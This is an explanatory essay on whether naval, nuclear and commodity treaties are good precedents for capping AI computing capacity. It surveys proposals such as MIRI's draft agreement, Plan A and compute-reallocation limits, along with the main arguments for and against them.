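# Naval, uranium and commodity limits as precedents for capping AI computing capacity

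## What a capacity cap is and which compute caps are proposed

A capacity cap is an agreed limit on what a party may own or produce, as opposed to a rule on how it uses what it has. Governments have adopted such caps in several fields. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of five powers' battleships. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and on its stock of enriched material. OPEC gives each member an oil production quota in barrels a day, and for parts of the twentieth century international agreements restricted exports of tin and coffee.

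Since 2023 a small number of researchers have proposed related limits on compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most want to delay AI systems that humans could not control. Advocates cite the older agreements as evidence that rival states can limit what they build, while critics cite them as evidence that such limits fail. How well the comparison holds depends on what a proposal would limit, and writers on AI use "cap" for several different things.

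### The parts of a cap

A working cap needs a unit, a baseline, a share for each party, a means of verification and an answer to a breach.

The unit of a cap is whatever the parties count, such as tons of warship, centrifuges, barrels or chips. It has to track what worries them, and it can stop doing so. For example, a company barred from adding chips can still hire people to find more efficient algorithms. This is substitution, in which competition moves from what the parties have capped to what they have not.

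The baseline is the starting figure from which the parties calculate each limit or cut, and the share is what each party ends up with. An example shows why negotiators fight over both. Suppose one country has 6 million AI chips and its rival has 2 million. If both cut their chips by a quarter from that baseline, they keep 4.5 million and 1.5 million, and the leader still has three times as many chips. If both accept a ceiling of 2 million, the leader gives up two thirds of its chips and the rival gives up none.

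Verification is how parties check that the others keep to the limit. It usually starts with declared sites, which are facilities that a party has reported and opened to checking. Gaining confidence that there are no undeclared sites is harder. Verification is harder still when the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has ordinary civilian uses as well as the use the limit is meant to prevent, because finding the equipment in a building is little evidence of how its owner is using it.

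The response to a breach can be a complaint, sanctions, a matching build-up or force. It has to come within the breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks the limit needs to reach what the limit was meant to prevent. Outsiders, the producers or states that the limit does not bind, may grow while the members do not.

Caps can also apply to a stock, such as ships, centrifuges or installed chips, or to a flow, such as barrels of oil per day or chips made per year. A cap on yearly chip output does not affect the chips already in service, and it lets the total grow by up to the permitted amount each year.

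A limit on a single act differs from a cap on capacity. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The agreement capped the size of each test but not the number of warheads either side could own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite that treaty as a precedent for limiting the size of an AI training run. Most proposals called "compute caps" resemble the test limit more than they resemble the naval treaty.

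### How to measure compute

Modern AI runs on specialized chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one problem. The same chips can do both of the main jobs in AI, training and inference. In training, they adjust the billions of internal numbers (parameters) that determine a model's behavior. Developers usually do this in a long first stage, pre-training, and then a shorter round of refinement, post-training. In inference, the chips run a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

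A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware, so slower hardware can complete the same run if it has more time. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

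Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed, they would take a little over a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years to complete a run of 10^24. Ten thousand H100s would finish the larger run in about 28 hours. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. A limit on the size of a run therefore has little effect if nobody knows who has ten thousand chips, and a limit on unmonitored chips makes a large secret run very slow.

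### Limits on the size of a training run

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early full treaty text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because better algorithms are expected to make a given amount of compute more dangerous over time. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware, and later negotiate over an agency to check the reports. They would also rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run and take suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

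Despite its title, this text does not limit how many chips a country may own. Neither does the policy plan *Taking control* (2023), which appeared at about the same time. Under that plan, the United States and the United Kingdom would adopt national compute caps before an international body enforces a global one. Its timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within twelve months of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but they did not do so.

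Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would likely cause human extinction. Their far more detailed draft has the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a new training run and adds a ceiling of 10^23 for post-training, which covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10^22 must be reported in advance, approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and limited to techniques on an approved list.

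The two drafts set the same numerical limit but would have quite different effects. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit ones. Weighted by bit length, as in the H100-equivalent formula, Miotti's ceiling is about twice as high. The more important difference is how the drafts treat existing models. The MIRI team estimates that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's text forbids possessing or using such systems, so read literally it would outlaw many models now in everyday use. The MIRI draft lets people keep running them, partly because developers have published the parameters of many, and no treaty can recall those files. Because these models would remain in use, the draft needs its separate limit on post-training.

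Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP slightly below the scale of strong models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, to leave a margin. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they call their numbers guesses. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what previously took nine times as much compute. Their draft therefore also prohibits some research on AI algorithms, the most contentious part of the plan, to stop developers from substituting better algorithms for compute.

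The draft would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a declared site. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a building, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. The limit also counts memory, so an owner could not avoid it by using slow chips that hold a lot of data. States would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, which they would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of a technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until that body certified their destruction.

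The limit of sixteen applies to chips that a party holds outside declared sites. Inside those sites, the agreement limits what the chips may be used for. The MIRI team acknowledges that a state that quit the agreement could break out quickly because the chips would still exist. They estimate that decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI project. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each of the two would have a veto.

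### Inspected data centers and a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed a different scheme in July 2026 in "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and the size of large data centers, and the planners expect to find about 98.5 percent. All of these chips then go to licensed data centers that the other side may audit, with monitoring equipment that Alexander says would take one or two years to get ready.

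The governments then limit how capable the AI systems can be. The ceiling rises at the same rate for both countries until the mid-2030s, when it stops at roughly the level of the most gifted humans while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe. Plan A relies on knowing where the chips are and does not aim to reduce their number, so compute still grows enormously. In the scenario, governments pay every citizen a sum tied to compute output, and that sum rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

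Some readers thought this was the wrong approach. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person who had worked on the scenario preferred a variant, "Plan A*", in which governments let algorithms improve and slow progress by heavily restricting the supply of compute. The commenter guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The suggestion is a few sentences long and specifies no unit, baseline or shares, but it is closer to a naval treaty or an oil quota than any of the detailed drafts are.

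### Limits on how companies divide their compute

The same group has since turned to measures that one government, or even the companies themselves, could start sooner. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for American regulators. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the leading models, enforced, for instance, by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. The third limits which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth, which would take more preparation, sets a maximum level of risk, as judged by outside assessors.

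In November two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), narrowed this to a single number. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that a company use no more than 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development, meaning any work that makes AI systems more capable, including work that also improves safety. In its example, a company today uses 64 percent for this work and 19 percent to serve customers. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit, classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases.

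They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors) by one year. They think a year is most likely not enough, and would use it to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

A percentage cap limits the share of its compute that a company can use for capabilities, but not its total compute. A company that goes from 64 to 15 percent cuts its capabilities compute to less than a quarter of its previous level, but once it owns 4.3 times as many chips, its capabilities compute is back to the original level. How long the cap works therefore depends on how fast the company buys hardware.

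Of these limits, only MIRI's rule of 16 H100-equivalents is a capacity cap in the strict sense, and it applies only outside declared sites. Miotti's thresholds, the 15 percent limit and Plan A's rising ceiling restrict how compute is used. This weakens the analogy with naval and commodity limits, though less than it may seem. Larsen and Dean point out that a company could obey a restriction on some of its compute while hiding or misreporting the rest. A limit on use therefore depends on an accurate count of chips, which a capacity cap would also need.

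### The politics of 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans, although the idea of slowing AI development quickly gained acceptance. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development but does not propose a cap. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but no company wanted to slow down without assurance that the others would not take advantage. Amodei wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on a "speed limit". President Trump replied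 that "Whoever wins AI, wins!", and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November, which Wu (2026) counts among the summit's modest results in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which restricts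 how AI is used but does not limit compute, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

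## The case that capacity caps have worked and can be copied

Advocates of a compute treaty claim that governments have already done, in other fields, most of what it would require. The fullest version of this claim is in MIRI's draft agreement, where Scher and colleagues follow each article with notes on older agreements that contain similar provisions.

### The agreements MIRI cites

MIRI's draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. The treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships of the day, and listed those ships by name. The parties also gave one another inventories of their capital ships and promised to give notice when they replaced one, which is the model for MIRI's register of chips. The draft also cites START I, the 1991 agreement that limited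 the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side had to retire more than 4,000 warheads.

The parallel is looser than it looks, because the MIRI draft limits training runs and scraps no chips.

The precedents for inspection come from nuclear and chemical arms control. Americans and Soviets (later Russians) carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in START I's first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production plants and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The precedent for monitoring chip factories is a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years,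 it let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to hide a banned missile.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for including it anyway. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

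Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its notes also mention the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program. The drafters admit in the notes that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

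Commodity agreements play little part in this argument. An article in the MIRI draft would let the executive council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no state could stockpile them before quitting the agreement. This would be a production quota, but the precedents given for it concern factory monitoring and export controls, not oil or coffee agreements.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's opening commitment follows Article I of the NPT, but Scher and colleagues want a stricter result than the NPT has delivered. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of that treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Scher and colleagues still credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But they regard a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable in danger to a mass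 thermonuclear exchange. The NPT's record is therefore much more encouraging to someone who hopes to slow AI down than to someone who thinks one exception would be fatal.

### Scher's caution

Aaron Scher, one of the draft's four authors, offered these precedents in a talk at the research organization FAR.AI as a reply to people who think that regulating AI is crazy (Scher, 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). He said that similar things "have been done before to some extent", but that this did not mean doing them again would be easy.

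Scher then gave reasons why AI may be harder to limit. Private companies build AI, while governments own the nuclear weapons. A warhead has an obvious and dangerous purpose, but an AI system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. Many people do not yet see AI as a threat. There is also far more money at stake than there was in the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Scher put the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion. A market's size and a company's share value are not directly comparable, and his own rough guess was that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals.

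An agreement to cap AI computing capacity has one advantage over naval limits. A state can gain an advantage by building a larger navy than its rival, but in Scher's view, a state that built a superintelligence it could not control would perish with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat, though those who doubted it would be as tempted to cheat as leaders bound by a naval treaty.

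The precedents partly answer the difficulty about private companies. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply. Its nuclear regulator posts two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends Plan A's chip rules by comparing them to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections. He concedes that the paperwork maddens doctors and patients, but most other people notice little. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

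### The argument as premises

Getting from these examples to a working compute cap takes several steps, which the advocates do not always separate. Put together, their argument has seven premises:

1. Rival governments have agreed to limit capacity that they valued, and have carried out the cuts.
2. Those limits held back what the parties feared, at least for a time.
3. Inspectors have caught serious cheating early enough for others to respond.
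4. Dangerous AI requires a great deal of compute, so a limit on compute limits the danger.
5. Governments can find and count AI chips, and can keep them from rule-breakers, about as well as they can with nuclear material.
6. Inspectors can check what a data center is doing without exposing its owner's secrets.
7. Leaders in Washington and Beijing come to fear an unrestrained race more than they dislike the limit.

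If all seven premises hold, the two governments could adopt a compute cap and police it. Only the historical record can support premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 to 6 depend on facts about chips and AI, so naval and nuclear history can't settle them. Premise 7 is a political forecast. Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but they expect that to change if leaders come to share their understanding of the risk.

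MIRI's list bears mainly on premise 1. MIRI writes that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and does not use the list to prove that past limits achieved their purpose. It bases its confidence that the plan would work mostly on facts about AI.

### Chips and uranium

The best-known argument that governments can find, count and withhold chips is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, several universities and other institutes. The paper compares compute with the other things developers need to build AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It rates compute high on four properties that make something easier to govern, and rates none of the others high on any of them. The researchers do not call for a ceiling on the number of chips a country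 may own, and they disagree among themselves about which policies are wise.

Data centers used to train leading models can be detected because they are so large. One may cover several football fields. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data center does not reveal which models it runs.

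Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to run a calculation has to own or rent the hardware, and two customers cannot use the same computing power at once. But once algorithms or data are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm.

Computing capacity is easier to quantify than talent because officials can count chips and measure the speed, memory and connections of each type. Nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs.

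The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-center graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip. The paper argues that compute may be easier to govern than nuclear technology in this respect, because there are between 6 and 59 manufacturers of each item on the list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries.

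Sastry and colleagues compare uranium processing with AI development. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it, lightly for power stations or heavily for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, and governments can intervene at measurable stages of each. The comparison is inexact because a chip is a machine, not the material being processed. An AI chip working on data is more like a centrifuge, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant.

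States manage nuclear material largely by accounting for it. They record who makes it, where it goes and how people use it, and they back the records with inspections, serial numbers, export controls and remote monitoring. Sastry and colleagues suggest that similar methods could follow chips from the factory to the data center. They partly credit the nuclear system for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism. This supports premise 2, but only modestly, because they do not try to separate the effect of the rules from other causes.

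They admit four weaknesses in the comparison:

- Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up, and inspectors lose the instruments on which much nuclear accounting depends.
- A capable model has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, which makes it harder to infer what its owner intends.
- The nuclear rules grew up over decades, mostly in response to crises, and they remain a patchwork.
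- A trained model is a file. Someone who steals the design of a bomb still needs the uranium, but someone who obtains a model's parameters can skip the training and run it on far less hardware.

The last weakness matters most for a compute cap. A limit on chips can prevent a training run, but it does little about a model that has already leaked. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also weaken the limit over time, which is why Sastry and colleagues suggest that governing compute may affect when dangerous abilities spread more than whether they do. That supports a weaker version of premise 4, which is enough for someone who wants to buy time.

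### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspection

Premise 3 has the most systematic support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the inspection systems for treaties that restrict the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. The few known serious attempts to cheat under these systems were all detected.

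Earlier, weaker inspection systems did fail. The IAEA mainly checked declared sites under its standard agreements, and it missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a bomb, working partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world found out only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, by one count that Baker cites, but none acquired them while still a member.

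This record has had few severe tests. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under an Additional Protocol, and few experts think Washington or Moscow ever tried to keep an arsenal far above its limit.

For each of the main obstacles to inspecting AI, Baker then looks for a nuclear case in which states overcame one at least as bad. Owners of data centers will worry about spies, but the Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear bases were, and under a later treaty inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. His rough calculations put the cost of inspecting large data centers below or close to what states already accept for nuclear sites. Governments also lack laws and habits for inspecting AI, but they once lacked them for nuclear sites too. The IAEA started with research reactors,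 then extended its checks to all of a country's declared facilities and later to undeclared ones.

Baker concludes that verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI training could become about as hard as the nuclear verification that succeeded, if two preparations come first. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with powers they can extend quickly. He does not address whether a treaty is desirable or what else might make negotiations fail. He also thought in 2023 that states would accept less of a burden from inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they worried less about AI.

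The first preparation matters more for some limits than for others. Baker's example rules, like most current compute proposals, concern how developers train models, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. A cap on only the number of chips could work without premise 6.

Three years after Baker's paper, that first preparation was far from complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed twenty technical methods for monitoring or restricting chips and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters built into the chip and mathematical proof of what a training run did, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Meanwhile, the concentration of chipmaking that would make such controls practical is declining. Ansari argues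 for the IAEA's standard, under which a device need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence.

Under MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors and cameras inside data centers rather than wait for such devices. If inspection could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning its owner's secrets, but governments would have to idle valuable hardware whenever inspection fell short.

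## The case that the precedents warn against a compute cap

Critics of a compute cap look at much the same history as MIRI and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a cap restrains only the parties that keep it, so an honest government falls behind a dishonest one. They also argue that compute is the wrong kind of thing to cap, even if every party is honest.

### Caps bind the party that keeps them

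The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the first objection in May 2026, the week before Trump met Xi in Beijing. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a treaty can hurt the government that obeys it if a rival leaves openly or stays and cheats in secret.

Japan's withdrawal from the naval limits is the example of open exit. By R Street's account, the limits seemed to work for about a decade, while the members built ships to suit the treaty instead of their own strategic needs. When Japan renounced the limits in 1934, the others were left with navies organized around rules their rival no longer accepted. R Street blames this failure partly on the difficulty of verification, but that explanation does not fit, since Japan announced that it was leaving. An open exit also frees the other members to build. The danger is the delay before they catch up, which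 could be long for a government that had kept its chip factories small to honor a cap.

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ and toxin weapons. It signed the treaty while greatly expanding its own program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1972. Soviet leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs, and they hid much of the work in Biopreparat, which passed for part of the civilian biotechnology industry. One of the six reasons Zilinskas gives for starting the program is that it could probably be kept secret. The outside world learned its extent only from 1989 onward, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia has since returned to denying it.

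R Street overstates the case when it says that the countries keeping the convention did not foresee the cheating. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence linked the deaths to an accident at a military site, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). Washington had good grounds for suspicion, but the convention gave it no right to send inspectors.

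The convention also harmed the United States less than R Street implies. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, and officials had concluded that such weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union cheated and gained a weapon that the United States had already decided to do without. AI differs because neither government regards it as useless.

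American openness did help the Soviets cheat. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. Secrecy also did harm. In the late 1960s, the United States spread false hints that it had a hidden biological program, which may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could show the other that it was complying.

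### What kind of precedent the bioweapons convention is

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons without setting numerical limits or providing for verification. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties that prohibit a weapon but leave the underlying technology available from treaties such as New START, which allow a weapon up to a fixed quantity. The convention is the first kind. It defines a weapon by its purpose, so the same anthrax culture may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a bomb factory. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, identifies the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness. President Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance in September 2025, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification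 System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that this cannot replace an agreement on verification, which the members have never reached.

Supporters of AI agreements cite the same failure as a reason for inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a survey that uses the Biological Weapons Convention as a case study, attributes the treaty's weakness to missing verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. The Soviet case does not count against treaties such as START I, whose inspectors visited missile bases. R Street concludes only that formal limits are dangerous where cheating is hard to detect. The bioweapons record cannot show whether cheating on a compute cap would be hard to detect.

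The comparison fits one part of MIRI's plan well, the ban on some algorithm research. A small team looking for a more efficient training method needs no stockpile, and its work resembles ordinary computer science. R Street's complaint that a compliant AI research program looks the same as a cheating one is strongest here. MIRI can't easily drop this ban because it guards against developers substituting better algorithms for computing power.

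### The argument from Versailles

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a national-security think tank, argues without relying on secrecy that the same treaty would bind the United States and China unequally. American courts enforce treaties at home, so American companies would mostly obey. In China the Communist Party stands above the law and could ensure that companies did not. Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to sign and cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted its armed forces after the First World War. They add that a slowdown for everyone would favor China, because it trails in leading models and in hardware.

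This is a stronger argument than the historical parallel that comes with it. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to punish them, so better inspection would have changed little. The victors imposed Versailles on a defeated country, while China would have to consent to a compute treaty and so would have more reason to comply. But if the victors failed to act against a weak Germany, it is fair to doubt that the United States would act against a strong China.

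They call the Soviet and Russian record of compliance extremely poor, whereas Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. Both judgments can be right, since his covers only those systems and theirs covers arms control with Moscow as a whole.

Some who distrust Beijing still favor talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in bad faith, but recommends a narrow dialogue backed by tighter export controls. R Street wants crisis channels and voluntary norms, modeled on the Cold War hotline. The May summit produced roughly that, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue.

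Inspection may make an agreement harder to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They had other differences, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode to describe a trap for AI agreements. Inspectors who can tell whether a training run broke the limit may also learn how a rival's best laboratory works. Fear of spying leads each government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents then cite the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Daley proposes testing inspection methods jointly before negotiating positions harden, though he expects this only to slow the cycle.

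### Compute as the wrong thing to cap

The second objection is R Street's claim that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," because nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that matches what the model can do. That may be true, but the detailed proposals don't rely on counting parameters. Scher and colleagues, for example, count FLOP and chips.

A better version of the objection is that compute tracks danger only for a while. Daley gives two reasons. Algorithms improve, which also worries MIRI's drafters, and models that reason at length before answering can gain abilities from extra compute during inference, without a new training run. He still considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of naval strength, so the useful comparison is how quickly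 each measure goes out of date.

Dodge and Hochberg reject the search for a unit altogether. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In their view, AI is a general capability, and countries compete over its industrial inputs, such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They also warn that agreements meant to encourage peaceful uses of a technology can spread dangerous ones. After President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, some of the nuclear technology and training that countries received for civilian purposes ended up in weapons programs. The warning applies to Plan A, which would make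 companies publish their research on algorithms.

This objection also counts against the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg support. They say that computing time is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on chips, cloud access and even chips already sold. Such controls amount to a ceiling on China's compute without China's consent, and officials can't enforce them without knowing where the chips are. The article itself gives evidence of how much gets through. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

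They can reply that a leaky export control still slows China and costs the United States mainly sales, whereas a leaky treaty would slow American developers while China carried on. That is a reason to prefer export controls to a treaty, but it depends on the first objection, that China would cheat, and not on the claim that compute is impossible to count.

### Why AI chips are not like uranium

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* disputes the comparison between AI chips and uranium, on which much of the case for chip tracking rests. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, by someone who advised the US government on chip export controls and thinks the danger from AI is real. The post argues that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity goes into almost everything, but a government can monitor uranium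 without monitoring the people who use electricity. AI chips are themselves the general-purpose technology, so controlling them extends to the work of everyone who depends on them.

The author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only dangerous computing while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that probably none exists. Whoever ran a worldwide system of chip control would hold great power, and at a time of democratic decline might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The author therefore asks advocates to weigh that risk against the one they want to reduce, but still accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

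On this argument, a treaty could cap the number of chips, which would protect users' privacy but take capacity away from hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. It could instead limit dangerous uses, which would spare the hospitals' capacity but require someone to check what they are running. Drafters face an easier choice with uranium because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched it.

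On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers that Plan A regulates chips costing around $40,000 each and leaves phones and laptops alone. The planners estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. He also notes that governments already make banks check their customers on ordinary payments, so a technology's wide use does not by itself rule out regulation. He accepts some real drawbacks, including an end to new open-weight models (which anyone can download) after 2030 and perhaps a temporary tax on consumer hardware.

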